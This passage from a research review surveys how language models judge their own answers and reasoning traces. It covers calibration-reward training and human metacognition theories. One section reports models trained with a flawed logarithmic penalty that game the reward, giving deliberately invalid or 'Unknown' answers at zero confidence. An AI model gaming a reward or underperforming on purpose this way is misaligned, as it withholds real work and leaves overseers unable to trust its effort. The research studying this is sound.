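The researchers then compared the models in pairs using Kendall's τ, a correlation that is 1 if the more confident model always does better and 0 if confidence and performance are unrelated. The average τ was 0.037 on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, asked here without the passages, and 0.025 on olympiad mathematics. Even these small values can arise without self-knowledge. If a weak model says "no" to everything and a strong one says "yes", the strong model is both more confident and more accurate. When Moran and Whiting compared only models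 with similar accuracy, the relationship disappeared on every benchmark except MATH.

On MATH, the average τ was 0.072, and the relationship persisted between models of similar accuracy. It came almost entirely from pairs of one reasoning model and one non-reasoning model, where the median τ was 0.129. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often tried to solve it first and based their reply on how the attempt went. Between two reasoning models, the relationship was not statistically significant.

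Moran and Whiting exclude this kind of attempt by definition, because they study whether a model can assess its capabilities without using them. Confidence based on an attempt still helps someone decide whether to trust an answer, but it is not privileged, because another model could attempt the problem too.

For each benchmark, the researchers also took a model with roughly median accuracy and confidence and asked it the same confidence question 20 times. They compared its share of "yes" replies with a simple regression on counts of text features, such as hedging words, digits and sentences. The regression used either the question alone, the question plus the reasoning the model wrote before its yes-or-no reply, or the question plus the model's separate attempt at an answer. The table gives the AUROC of each method for predicting whether the model answered correctly.

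| Benchmark | Model | Its own judgements | Average judgement of all models | Regression on question | Regression with confidence reasoning | Regression with answer attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench (legal reasoning) | Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 | 0.662 | 0.788 | 0.766 |
| MATH | GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 | 0.634 | 0.703 | 0.756 |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 | 0.635 | 0.706 | 0.657 |
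| SciCode (scientific programming) | Llama 3.1-70B | 0.590 | 0.657 | 0.543 | 0.539 | 0.858 |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 | 0.564 | 0.619 | 0.754 |
| SQuAD | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 | 0.502 | 0.683 | 0.579 |

The regression on the question and confidence reasoning beat the model's own judgements on three of the six benchmarks, LegalBench, MATH and MMLU-Pro. On MATH and MMLU-Pro, the regression on the question alone was about as good as the model's judgements, so the improvement of about 0.07 came from the confidence reasoning. The model had that reasoning in its context when it replied "yes" or "no", but it apparently didn't use all the information there. However, the regression had the advantage of learning from answers marked right or wrong.

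The answer attempts contained even more information on some benchmarks. On SciCode, adding features of the attempt raised the regression's AUROC from 0.543 to 0.858. The model gave its confidence before making the attempt, so it could not have used that information. Another model, or a person, could use it just by counting words.

Each of the 20 models judged whether it could answer a question itself. The average of these judgements predicted the single model's success better than its own judgements did in every row except MMLU-Pro, where the two were almost equal. This doesn't show that any one of the models was a better judge, because averaging over different models cancels some of their individual errors. None of the models reread its own trace, so the study didn't test whether a model could learn something about itself by doing so.

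### Checking one's own solutions

Judging a finished solution is closer to rereading a trace. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had models judge their own solutions, solutions from other models in the same family, and solutions from other families. The study used 37 models and nine sets of problems. The judge could reason before giving a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". The prompt always presented the solution as a student's answer, so a model was not told when the solution was its own.

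They measured how much a judge would help if the system kept sampling solutions until the judge accepted one:

verifier gain = share of accepted solutions that are right − share of all solutions that are right

Suppose 60 of 100 solutions are right, and a judge accepts 54 of those and 16 of the 40 wrong ones. About 77% of the accepted solutions are right, a gain of 17 percentage points over the full set. If the judge accepts 32 of the wrong ones instead of 16, the gain falls to about 3 points.

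Lu and colleagues found that models gained least from judging their own solutions and most from judging those of other model families. A judge accepted wrong solutions more often when its own solutions were similar to those of the model it was judging. The researchers compared Qwen models before and after training that included reinforcement learning for reasoning. After training, the models accepted more of their own wrong solutions and gained less from checking their own work, but more from checking other families' work.

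One explanation is that reasoning models have already corrected the mistakes they can find. Phrases such as "let me check" or "wait" appeared in 96% of solutions from the Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The model is likely to miss the remaining mistakes again. A different model has different gaps in its knowledge, so it may catch some of these mistakes.

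The comparison may exaggerate the disadvantage of self-judgement. A strong model's own solutions leave less room for improvement than solutions from other model families, which include very small models whose mistakes are easier to spot. Two strong models may also write similar solutions whose remaining mistakes are hard for any judge to find, so a judge may accept them for that reason rather than because they resemble its own. Xiao and colleagues' grid is a fairer comparison because every judge sees answers from the same set of models.

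None of these experiments gives a long trace both to the model that wrote it and to another model that is equally good at the task. A fair test would do this, because a stronger model may judge the trace better simply because it knows more.

### The same mistake in a different turn

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a 2024 survey, noted several reports of models failing to correct or even detect their own mistakes, at least in certain conditions. A model may fail because it lacks the knowledge to recognize the mistake, or because it has the knowledge but doesn't use it.

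Tsui separated these causes by inserting the same mistake into a conversation in two ways. In one version, the mistake was in the model's own turn, and the model continued from there. In the other, it was in the user's turn, and the model replied. The score was how often the model went on to reach the right answer:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the mistake in the model's turn / accuracy with it in the user's turn)

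A model's blind spot is the relative drop in how often it reaches the right answer when the mistake is in its own turn rather than the user's. A drop from 80% to 28%, for example, is a blind spot of 65%. The average across 14 non-reasoning models was 64.5%. The problems ranged from trivial questions, such as simple sums, to multi-step mathematics.

Whether the models fixed a mistake depended partly on whose turn it was in. Tsui computed the average difference in activations between mistakes in the user's turn and mistakes in the model's own turn, then used it to shift the models' activations towards the user-turn state. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B then corrected more of the mistakes in their own turns. Adding "Wait" after the mistake worked even better, reducing the average blind spot by 89.3%, although it hardly moved the activations in that direction.

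Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, though the smaller R1-Distill-Llama-8B still had one of 49% on the trivial questions. R1-Distill-Llama-70B reached the right answer on 92% of school mathematics problems when the mistake was in its own turn and 89% when it was in the user's. Tsui attributes most of the difference to training data, because most examples used to train ordinary chat models contain no words such as "wait" or "hold on", while typical examples from reasoning models contain dozens. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 such examples reduced its blind spot by 76%.

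This seems to conflict with Lu and colleagues' finding that reasoning models gain little from checking their own solutions, but the two studies tested different kinds of mistakes. Tsui inserted mistakes that the models could often recognize, whereas Lu and colleagues' models had to find mistakes that had survived their own reasoning. When Tsui moved mistakes that models had made naturally and left uncorrected to the user's turn, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Changing who appears to have made a mistake helps models catch a small share of real mistakes, and they may lack the knowledge to catch the rest.

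The models being tested also didn't write the inserted mistakes, so the 64.5% figure measures the effect of which turn a mistake appears in, not who wrote it. A model is also partway through continuing the text in its own turn, and Tsui's design can't separate the effect of this from the effect of the text being labeled as the model's own. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes moving a review to a new session so that the work no longer appears as the model's own output. It predicts that this will avoid the blind spot but doesn't measure the blind spot directly. Reasoning models should gain less from this, since most of them already had little blind spot.

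### A wrong final line

One experiment, in *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026), compared a model's own solutions with solutions from another source. Garcia took correct solutions to school mathematics problems and replaced the answer in the last line with a wrong one. Qwen2.5-3B read each solution and gave its own answer. It repeated the wrong answer 63% of the time with pre-written solutions and 69% of the time with solutions it had written itself. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24), and a model with a special grasp of its own reasoning should have repeated the wrong answer less often with its own solutions.

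The model could often have worked out the right answer. In a related test with 200 problems, Garcia removed the last line, and the model answered 58% correctly from the remaining steps, compared with 6% from the question alone. The model also followed the stated answer when Garcia corrupted the steps but kept the correct last line, giving the right answer 95% of the time. A model that reads a trace this way is a poor judge of it, because it takes the conclusion as given and makes little use of the steps that might contradict it.

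The position of the wrong answer also mattered. Qwen2.5-7B repeated it 59% of the time when it came at the end of the working, but only 2% when it came in a header before the question.

Larger Qwen2.5 models followed wrong final lines much less often, with the share falling from 59% at 7 billion parameters to 6% at 14 billion and 1% at 32 billion. Garcia compared a model's own working with pre-written working only at 3 billion parameters, and recorded the model's answers but not its confidence in them. Since the 32-billion-parameter model rarely follows an obviously contradictory final line, a similar test of newer models would need subtler mistakes, placed in the working itself.

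## Can training make later confidence draw more on the trace?

Training can make a model's confidence much better calibrated and somewhat better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Showing that a trained model draws more on its trace is harder, because it can get much of the reward just by learning which kinds of questions it tends to get wrong. The best evidence that training can teach a model to read its own attempts comes from a method in which it judges right and wrong solutions to the same problem.

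### Paying for honest confidence

Ordinary reasoning training gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.6 whether it says it is 60% or 95% sure. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) notes that nothing in this reward lowers confidence in a wrong answer. Abstaining also earns no more than a wrong answer, so guessing has a higher expected reward even when the model is unlikely to be right.

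Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty for misjudged confidence. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards:

reward = outcome − (confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is again 1 or 0, and the penalty is the squared gap that the Brier score averages. With a 60% chance of being right, the model can now expect:

- at a confidence of 0.6: 0.6 × (1 − 0.4²) − 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.36
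- at a confidence of 0.95: 0.6 × (1 − 0.05²) − 0.4 × 0.95² ≈ 0.24

For any chance p of being right and any stated confidence q, the sum simplifies to:

expected reward = p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when q equals p, so the model gets the highest expected reward by reporting its confidence honestly. That reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model still has an incentive to give better answers. Adding a calibration term could have removed this incentive, because a model can be perfectly calibrated by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence. Under RLCR, doing so gets a reward of exactly 0, which is less than the expected reward for an honest attempt with any chance of success. The difference is small on hard questions, however. An answer with a 10% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.10 under the ordinary reward and only 0.01 under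 RLCR.

The same reward also prepares a model to abstain, as *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) shows. Suppose a system releases an answer only if the model's confidence reaches a target t. A right answer scores 1 − t, a wrong one scores −t, and abstaining scores 0. Averaged over every target from 0 to 1, the score is:

outcome × confidence − confidence²/2

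This is half the RLCR reward, so RLCR trains the model for all targets at once. Damani and colleagues compared it with a simpler scheme that gives a reward of 0.5 for saying "I don't know". That scheme teaches the model to judge only whether its chance of being right is above one half. The resulting model's confidence had an ECE of 0.31, against 0.03 for RLCR. The comparison is a little unfair, since the researchers had to forbid that model to abstain and ask it for a confidence rating it had not been trained to give.

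### When wrong answers pay more

A penalty based on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome also makes honesty the best policy, but it can break the incentive to answer well. For an honest model with a 60% chance of being right, the expected reward is:

0.6 + 0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4 ≈ −0.07

A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero scores 0, which is more than the model would score by trying. Damani and colleagues prove a general condition that prevents this. When the model honestly reports its confidence p, the penalty after a right answer must never exceed the penalty after a wrong one by more than the bonus for being right. The squared penalty gives a difference of 1 − 2p, which is never above 1, but the logarithmic penalty gives ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero.

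One test was a guessing game in which the model saw up to five draws from five options with unknown odds and predicted the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer with a confidence of zero. The model trained with the squared penalty got 34% right, with an ECE of 0.02. The one trained with the logarithmic penalty gave the invalid answer almost every time, so it had perfect calibration but zero accuracy. On a real set of questions, the logarithmic version behaved normally and did only slightly worse than RLCR.

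Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, did find the problem on real questions. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with several rewards, each including a bonus for a correct answer. The table shows the model's accuracy on a version of HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from different paragraphs, and on DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems.

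| Penalty on confidence | Chance of success below which a wrong answer pays more | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Squared, as in RLCR | Never | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Squared, doubled | 50% | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Logarithmic | 65% | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

On HotpotQA, the models trained with the two flawed rewards lost proportionally more accuracy on the hard questions, as the theory predicts. Some replied "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. This is not necessarily good abstention, because the logarithmic reward encourages a model to give up even on questions it would get right 60% of the time. The same rewards did little damage on an easier set of mathematics problems, so the effect is not inevitable.

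Even when a reward gives no incentive for wrong answers, the shape of its penalty affects the confidence a model reports. Tan, Lin and colleagues designed some rewards that punish slight overconfidence less than slight underconfidence, and others that do the reverse. The trained models mostly erred in the direction their rewards punished less. A change in a model's average confidence after training may therefore reflect the reward, with no change in how the model uses its reasoning trace.

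### What RLCR changed

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. For each question, they removed none, one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer it. The model wrote a trace and an answer, then an analysis of what might be wrong and a confidence from 0 to 1. They also trained a version with the ordinary reward, and a separate 7B classifier that read this version's solutions and estimated whether they were right. The last three columns show averages over six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

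| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA AUROC | HotpotQA Brier | HotpotQA ECE | Other accuracy | Other AUROC | Other ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary reward, rated by classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

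The model trained with the ordinary reward got 37% of the HotpotQA questions wrong. Its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37, the same as if it had claimed to be 100% sure of every answer. RLCR cut the ECE to 0.03 with almost no loss of accuracy.

Most of that improvement could come from a change of scale. A model that gave every answer a confidence of 0.62 would have an ECE of about zero and a Brier score of 0.24, not far from RLCR's 0.21. The rise in AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69 is better evidence, because a constant rating cannot produce it. But some of the information was available without the new reward, since the token probabilities of the ordinary model's answers, though inflated, ranked them with an AUROC of 0.72.

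On the other datasets, RLCR's AUROC was still 0.68, but its ECE rose to 0.21. The gains also depend on the starting model. On HotpotQA, training Qwen3-8B with RLCR gave an AUROC of only 0.58, compared with 0.53 for the ordinary reward, and RLCR's ECE was still 0.23.

In another run, Damani and colleagues took the model trained with the ordinary reward and then trained only its analysis and confidence, using the squared penalty alone. Its ECE fell to 0.08, but its AUROC was 0.53, barely better than guessing.

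Another obstacle is that reinforcement learning can use only the confidence values that appear in the model's sampled answers, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes. The model answers each question many times, and training makes the answers that earn higher rewards more likely. If the model gives 95% confidence every time, training can't reinforce 60%, even if 60% would earn a higher reward.

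### Does the written analysis do the work?

The analysis that the model writes after its answer improves calibration, but much less than RLCR's reward does. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09 on HotpotQA and from 0.21 to 0.26 on the other datasets. When they asked the model trained with the ordinary reward to write an analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

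The experiment removed the analysis only at test time, from a model that had always written one in training. A model trained without analyses might have learned to do as well, or writing them in training might have taught this model something it could later use without writing one. Either way, the model could still see the original trace, so the experiment doesn't show whether its confidence depended on that trace.

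In a second experiment, Damani and colleagues tested whether the analysis helps another model find errors. They trained two kinds of classifier to predict whether an answer was right. One read the ordinary model's solutions, which contain no analysis. The other read the RLCR model's output, including the analysis but not the final confidence number. With 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters, the classifiers that read the analysis predicted correctness better. With 7 billion parameters, both kinds did about equally well.

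This suggests that the analysis makes information easier to read but adds little that a capable reader couldn't get from the solution. Alternatively, the analysis may reveal the model's verdict in its wording, which a small classifier could learn to detect. Neither classifier used only the question and the answer as input, so the test can't show that the solutions contain information beyond those two.

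The mathematics results fit the idea of readability. After RLCR training on mathematics problems, the model's analyses were mostly generic, with little about particular steps, and the AUROC was 0.67. Adding a short warm-up before this training, in which the model learned from 500 step-by-step analyses by DeepSeek-R1, raised the AUROC to 0.78, matching a 7B classifier that read the ordinary model's plain solutions. However, accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%, mostly because the model had started putting stray numbers in its answers. An extra line in the prompt recovered most of the loss.

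*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) examined activations and reached a compatible conclusion. Calibration training seemed to sharpen a signal that the pretrained model already had, late in its processing, and to leave the reasoning largely unchanged.

### Rating the reasoning as well as the answer

If the problem is that models ignore weaknesses in their reasoning, one remedy is to have them rate the reasoning too. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, ask for one confidence in the reasoning and another in the answer, and subtract an extra penalty from the RLCR reward:

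- after a right answer: λ₁ × (answer confidence − reasoning confidence)²
- after a wrong answer: λ₂ × (reasoning confidence)²

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each part counts. With Qwen2.5-7B trained on mathematics, the method had an ECE of 0.16 on other subjects, compared with 0.20 for RLCR. AUROC stayed at 0.54, so the model's confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

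The new terms could lower ECE without making the model read its trace more closely. With both terms, the reward is no longer highest when the model states its actual chance of being right. If both weights are 1 and that chance is 60%, the reward is highest when the model states a confidence of about 0.48 in the answer and 0.29 in the reasoning. A model that is overconfident on unfamiliar subjects would look better calibrated if its stated confidence fell for any reason. Testing each term without the other also suggests that the penalty after wrong answers produced the improvement in ECE. That penalty alone gave an ECE of 0.15 and an AUROC of 0.53, while the other term alone gave 0.21 and 0.55.

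The results for Qwen3-8B support the method better. AUROC was 0.83 on mathematics, up from 0.76 with RLCR, and 0.69 on other subjects, up from 0.66. A stronger model may produce useful ratings of its reasoning, but both ratings still come from the model itself, and nobody checked the individual steps during training.

### Learning which questions are hard

In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a probe to estimate the chance that a model's answer was right from its activations between the end of the trace and the start of the answer. They replaced every confidence number in the model's own traces with the probe's estimate, then trained a fresh copy of the base model on the edited text. One trace from Qwen3-14B originally gave around 85% confidence that York was the first British city to be a European City of Culture. The correct answer is Glasgow,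 and the edit lowered the confidence to 66%.

The trained model needs no probe when it answers. The ECE of its stated confidence fell with training from 0.178 to 0.024 on TriviaQA, and from 0.542 to 0.113 on factual questions from other sources.

Xi and colleagues also tested whether the probe detects failed attempts or only hard questions, by calculating its AUROC among attempts at the same question. It was 0.65 for Qwen3-14B and 0.64 for Ministral-3-8B, well below its AUROC over all questions. These values were also no better than those from counting how often each answer came up. The probe's predictions therefore reflected something about the particular attempt, but mostly reflected which questions the model could answer.

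They then replaced each attempt's label with the average for its question, which removes all information specific to the attempt. The ECE on other factual questions improved slightly, to 0.099. A model can therefore be very well calibrated without judging its trace.

Labels of this kind can still change how a model reasons. In *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.2-3B answer each school mathematics problem ten times and used the share of right answers as the confidence label. They trained the model only on the words that state its confidence, not on its reasoning or answers. After training, 20% of its solutions included self-checking, such as "let me double-check", up from under 1.5%. Self-checking was most common and solutions were longest when confidence was low.

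On GSM8K, the model's accuracy rose from 68.7% to 71.3% and its AUROC from 0.51 to 0.81. With random labels, the solutions stayed about as short as before training, so accurate labels seem to have made the model write more. Even with random labels, though, the ECE fell from 0.21 to about 0.11.

Jang and colleagues describe the self-checking as emergent. Training on the confidence words changes weights that the model also uses to reason, so a stronger internal signal that a question is hard could affect both its reasoning and its stated confidence. That signal would then be useful during the reasoning, before the model states any confidence, but this would not show that the later rating depends on what the checks found.

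### Judging right and wrong attempts at the same problem

In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta (2026) had Qwen3-4B solve a mathematics problem eight times, then chose one right and one wrong solution. The model wrote four critiques of each solution, and each critique ended with a confidence from 0 to 1. A judge whose confidence depended only on the problem's difficulty would rate both solutions the same, so it could score no better than 0.5 at telling right from wrong.

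The researchers rewarded solutions only for correctness and critiques only with the squared-gap reward, so the model had nothing to gain by answering wrongly on purpose. They compared this model with a version trained only to solve problems and prompted to rate its finished solutions. The figures are averages over four mathematics benchmarks and GPQA-Diamond.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy when confidence is at least 0.5 |
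|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65.0% | 0.67 | 0.278 | 67.6% |
| Trained to solve | 78.0% | 0.61 | 0.195 | 78.6% |
| Trained to solve and judge | 79.1% | 0.84 | 0.107 | 82.8% |

The gain in AUROC is much larger than in most of the other studies, and it extends to the science questions in GPQA-Diamond, where AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.76. Some of the gain still reflects question difficulty, because each AUROC is computed across different questions. The model can also use up to 4,096 tokens for its critique, which is enough to solve many of the problems again, so it could rate an answer accurately without relying on the original solution.

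In a related experiment in the same work, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to label its own solutions correct or incorrect. On MATH-500, a randomly chosen solution was right 52.3% of the time, while the one the model rated highest was right 60.9% of the time. All the candidates were attempts at the same problem, so the model's ratings must have separated some good attempts from bad ones, or at least favored the answer it gave most often. A plain majority vote did better, at 63.1%, and weighting the votes by the model's verdicts raised this to 65.3%.

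The weighted vote also gained a point on GPQA-Diamond, but the verdicts there were right only 51.8% of the time, so small gains may be noise. In the published examples, the model caught a mistake when it put the answer back into the original equation. When it worked through the problem again, it repeated the mistake and approved the answer. On a science question, it compared the answer with its new guess.

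The Qwen model's confidence also helped with unanswerable questions, although the model had trained only on answerable ones. In one problem, nine of Haley's trees died in a typhoon, and the question is how many more died than survived. In its trace, the model notes that the total is missing, assumes that all the trees died, and answers 9. In its critique, it then points out that the problem doesn't include this assumption, and gives the answer a 10% chance of being right. The model answered despite the doubt in its trace, but the weakness it had identified there lowered its later rating.

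Finlay and colleagues train a model's confidence rating before reasoning on the share of attempts that succeed, and its rating afterwards on whether that particular answer is right. In the 7B model, this cut expected calibration error (ECE) on mathematics by 52.5% compared with the best single-rating method. The distinction between the two ratings matters in practice because, according to *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026), some training methods leave a model with useful confidence before it reasons but unreliable confidence afterwards, and others do the opposite.

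### Comparing sound and flawed traces

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, taught models about the quality of traces before any reinforcement learning. They collected solutions to 8,556 mathematics problems from three Qwen3 models and paired them. A much larger model judged each pair eight times, deciding which trace was more trustworthy or whether both were good or both were bad. They kept only pairs on which at least five verdicts agreed. They included nearly 13,000 pairs in which a smaller model was right and a larger one was wrong, so that style and length would be less reliable guides.

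The model learned to reproduce these comparisons, then went through the usual training in mathematics. At 14 billion parameters, it scored 69.4% on mathematics, compared with 67.2% for a model trained without the comparison stage. Without any prompt to abstain, its F1 score on AbstentionBench, which combines precision and recall, was about five points higher.

This is evidence that practice in judging traces can improve decisions about when to answer. But the comparisons included the correct answer to every problem, which the model never has when it judges its own work. The model may also have learned about good reasoning in general from the larger model. Li and colleagues measured abstention when the model first answers a question, so the higher score could come from better reasoning about flawed questions rather than from better judgment of a finished trace.

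## Is judging one's own trace a form of self-monitoring?

Judging one's own trace is self-monitoring if the term means tracking the quality of one's own thinking in a way that can guide what one does next. Some researchers also require access to oneself that an outside observer lacks, and nobody has shown that a model rereading a long trace has such access. The field has no agreed definition. Liu and colleagues' survey found that "metacognition" often means simply reflecting on an output and revising it, while some researchers use it for judging one's own competence from internal representations.

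Psychologists and philosophers also disagree about how people judge their own thinking. According to some theories, people's access to their own thinking is much less special than common sense suggests.

### Where human confidence comes from

*Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) compares three accounts of confidence using a simple task in which a person says whether something on a screen is moving left or right. On each attempt, the person's brain receives a noisy signal, X, which averages −1 for leftward motion and +1 for rightward motion. The person answers "right" when X is above zero.

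On a first-order account, the evidence behind the choice also determines the confidence. If both directions are equally common and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, then:

P(rightward | X) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2X))

The person answers "right" with a confidence of 0.52 when X is 0.05 and 0.88 when X is 1. Confidence never falls below 0.5, because the person would have answered "left" if the evidence had favoured it. A first-order account therefore can't explain why people often notice a mistake immediately after making it.

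On a second kind of account, which Pleskac and Busemeyer developed in 2010, evidence keeps accumulating after the choice. Suppose X is 0.3, so the person answers "right" with a confidence of 0.65. If another piece of evidence then arrives with a value of −1, the total becomes −0.7 and confidence in "right" falls to 0.20. *Neural evidence accumulation persists after choice to inform metacognitive judgments* reports brain recordings in which evidence kept accumulating after a choice, even without further sensory input.

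Fleming and Daw propose a more general, second-order account, in which people infer how well they decided partly from what they did. In their example, an actor watches a screen and answers, and a rater watches the same screen and says how likely the actor is to be right. The rater can't see the actor's evidence, but knows what the actor answered, how reliable the actor is, and how strongly the actor's evidence correlates with the rater's own. Fleming and Daw suggest that a single person does a similar calculation, basing the decision on one piece of evidence and confidence in it on another.

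On this account, an action is itself evidence. Suppose the rater's own evidence is exactly neutral, and both people's evidence has a standard deviation of 1, so the actor is right 84% of the time. If ρ is the correlation between their evidence and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the rater's confidence in the actor's answer should be:

confidence = Φ(√((1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)))

With no correlation, this value is 0.84, because the rater can rely on the actor's record. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 0.72. As the correlation approaches 1, the value falls toward 0.5, because the actor has seen almost nothing the rater hasn't.

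High correlation between the actor and the rater also makes mistakes harder to detect, since whatever misled the actor probably misled the rater too. A model has a similar problem when it checks an answer with the same weights that produced it. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that models gained least from judging their own solutions.

The second-order account predicts that people should judge their accuracy better after acting than before. Fleming and Daw cite an experiment in which people decided whether a word was the solution to an anagram they had studied. Those who rated their confidence after deciding were better at telling their right decisions from their wrong ones than those who rated it first. The account also predicts lower confidence after acting, but the difference in confidence was not statistically significant. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making*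 reports two further experiments in which people judged their accuracy better when they had information about their own action. In the second, they were also less confident when they had it. Fleming and Daw don't claim that all human confidence works this way.

Each account has a rough counterpart in language models. Token-probability confidence resembles the first-order account, because the same probabilities determine both answer and confidence. A critique written after the answer can supply later evidence. Judging a finished answer from its trace is closest to the second-order account, but the model has thousands of words about how it reached the answer, while Fleming and Daw's rater sees only a choice between left and right.

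A confidence below 0.5 is weaker evidence against a first-order account when a question has many possible answers, because even the most likely answer may have a low probability. A model that gives one answer and then rates another as more likely is clearer evidence against that account.

The second-order account also suggests that the training results could come from a model learning which kinds of questions it tends to get wrong, rather than learning to read its traces more closely. Such learning would correct a mistaken belief about its own reliability. In Fleming and Daw's simulations, a mistaken belief about the actor's reliability was enough to make confidence too high or too low, even when the evidence stayed the same.

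### Interpreting one's own thoughts

The philosopher Peter Carruthers goes further than Fleming and Daw and argues that people learn about their own beliefs and decisions in the same way that they learn about other people's. In *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* (Carruthers, 2011), he describes a single "mindreading" faculty that interprets evidence from the senses. In a person's own case, that evidence also includes inner speech and mental images, which nobody else can perceive. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a review of *The Opacity of Mind*, the book behind the essay, traces the idea to Gilbert Ryle, who wrote in 1949 that the methods for learning about oneself and others are "much the same".

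Carruthers relies heavily on experiments in which people misreport their own attitudes. In a typical one, students who oppose higher tuition fees write an essay in favour of them. Some sign a statement that they chose freely to write it, and others believe they had little choice. Afterwards, only the first group reports weaker opposition to the fees, although its essays are usually no better argued than the other group's. If researchers first ask how important the issue is, students may instead say that it matters little, and then report as much opposition as before.

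According to Carruthers, the students feel bad about having freely argued for something harmful, and pick whichever reply makes them feel better. If they had direct access to their real opinion, they would notice that they were lying and feel worse.

One published reply to the essay raises a difficulty. If I hear myself say inwardly that fees should not rise, I can conclude that I believe it only if I have reason to think that my inner speech usually matches my beliefs. It is hard to see how I could have checked this without more direct access to my beliefs.

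Judging whether its answer is right is less of a problem for a language model. It can learn which signs in a trace tend to go with mistakes from answers that someone else has marked right or wrong, so it doesn't need to observe its own states directly.

Others have doubted that Carruthers's theory leaves people with any special authority about themselves. Allen and May, in *Does opacity undermine privileged access?*, consider whether extra sensory evidence might still let people know their own minds more reliably, and conclude that the theory cannot clearly preserve this advantage.

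A reasoning model's trace is the closest thing it has to inner speech, and a developer can show it to someone else. If a model judged itself only by interpreting its trace, an equally capable reader with the same text would have the same evidence and method. Users of OpenAI's models lack this evidence only because the company hides the raw reasoning from them.

### Three ways to judge an answer from its trace

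A model that sees its question, answer and trace again could be doing at least three things:

1. It could solve the problem again and compare the new answer with the old one. The trace may save some work, but the judgement doesn't depend on it.
2. It could read cues in the text, such as a failed check or a late change of answer, as any capable reader could.
3. It could draw on internal states that the text doesn't show, such as activations reflecting how well it learned a fact.

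Suppose a trace gives a scientist's year of birth, notes that she would then have graduated at nine, and still answers with that year. If someone deletes the sentence about her age, a model that judges the answer by working it out again should be about as confident as before. A model that relies on cues in the trace should become more confident, because the warning is gone. A model with some internal sign that it barely remembers the date should remain doubtful, while an outside reader without that sign would not.

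The table applies this reasoning to four changes that leave the question and answer the same. "Advantage" means how much better the model judges its own traces than an equally able outside reader judges them.

| Change to the trace | Solving again | Reading cues | Using internal states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove it | Little change, if the model has room to reason | Judgement gets worse | Judgement gets worse only if the useful states arise over the trace and not over the question or answer |
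| Paraphrase it, keeping every step | Little change | Little change if the cues are in the steps, more if they are in the wording | The advantage may shrink, because new wording produces new activations |
| Delete a visible sign of error | Little change | Confidence rises | Confidence rises less than an outside reader's |
| Swap it for another model's trace with the same answer | Little change | Confidence follows the cues in the new trace | The advantage disappears |

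Removing the trace is the most obvious experiment, but it can't separate the last two possibilities. If the model's judgments get worse, the cause could be the loss of either cues or activations. The experiment can also miss a model that uses cues when they are available and solves the problem again when they aren't. Limiting how much the model can write before its verdict makes solving the problem again harder, although a model can still solve easy problems without writing anything.

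Swapping traces between two models is the best test for private information, but only if both models judge both sets. If Llama judges its own traces better than it judges Qwen's, its own may be easier to judge. If each model also judges its own traces better than the other model judges them, neither easier traces nor a stronger judge can explain the whole pattern.

The effect of paraphrasing is harder to interpret. If Llama has only weakly learned a date, its activations may reflect this however the sentence is worded, so its advantage could remain after paraphrasing. But paraphrasing should remove the advantage if it depended on the exact state Llama was in when it wrote the sentence.

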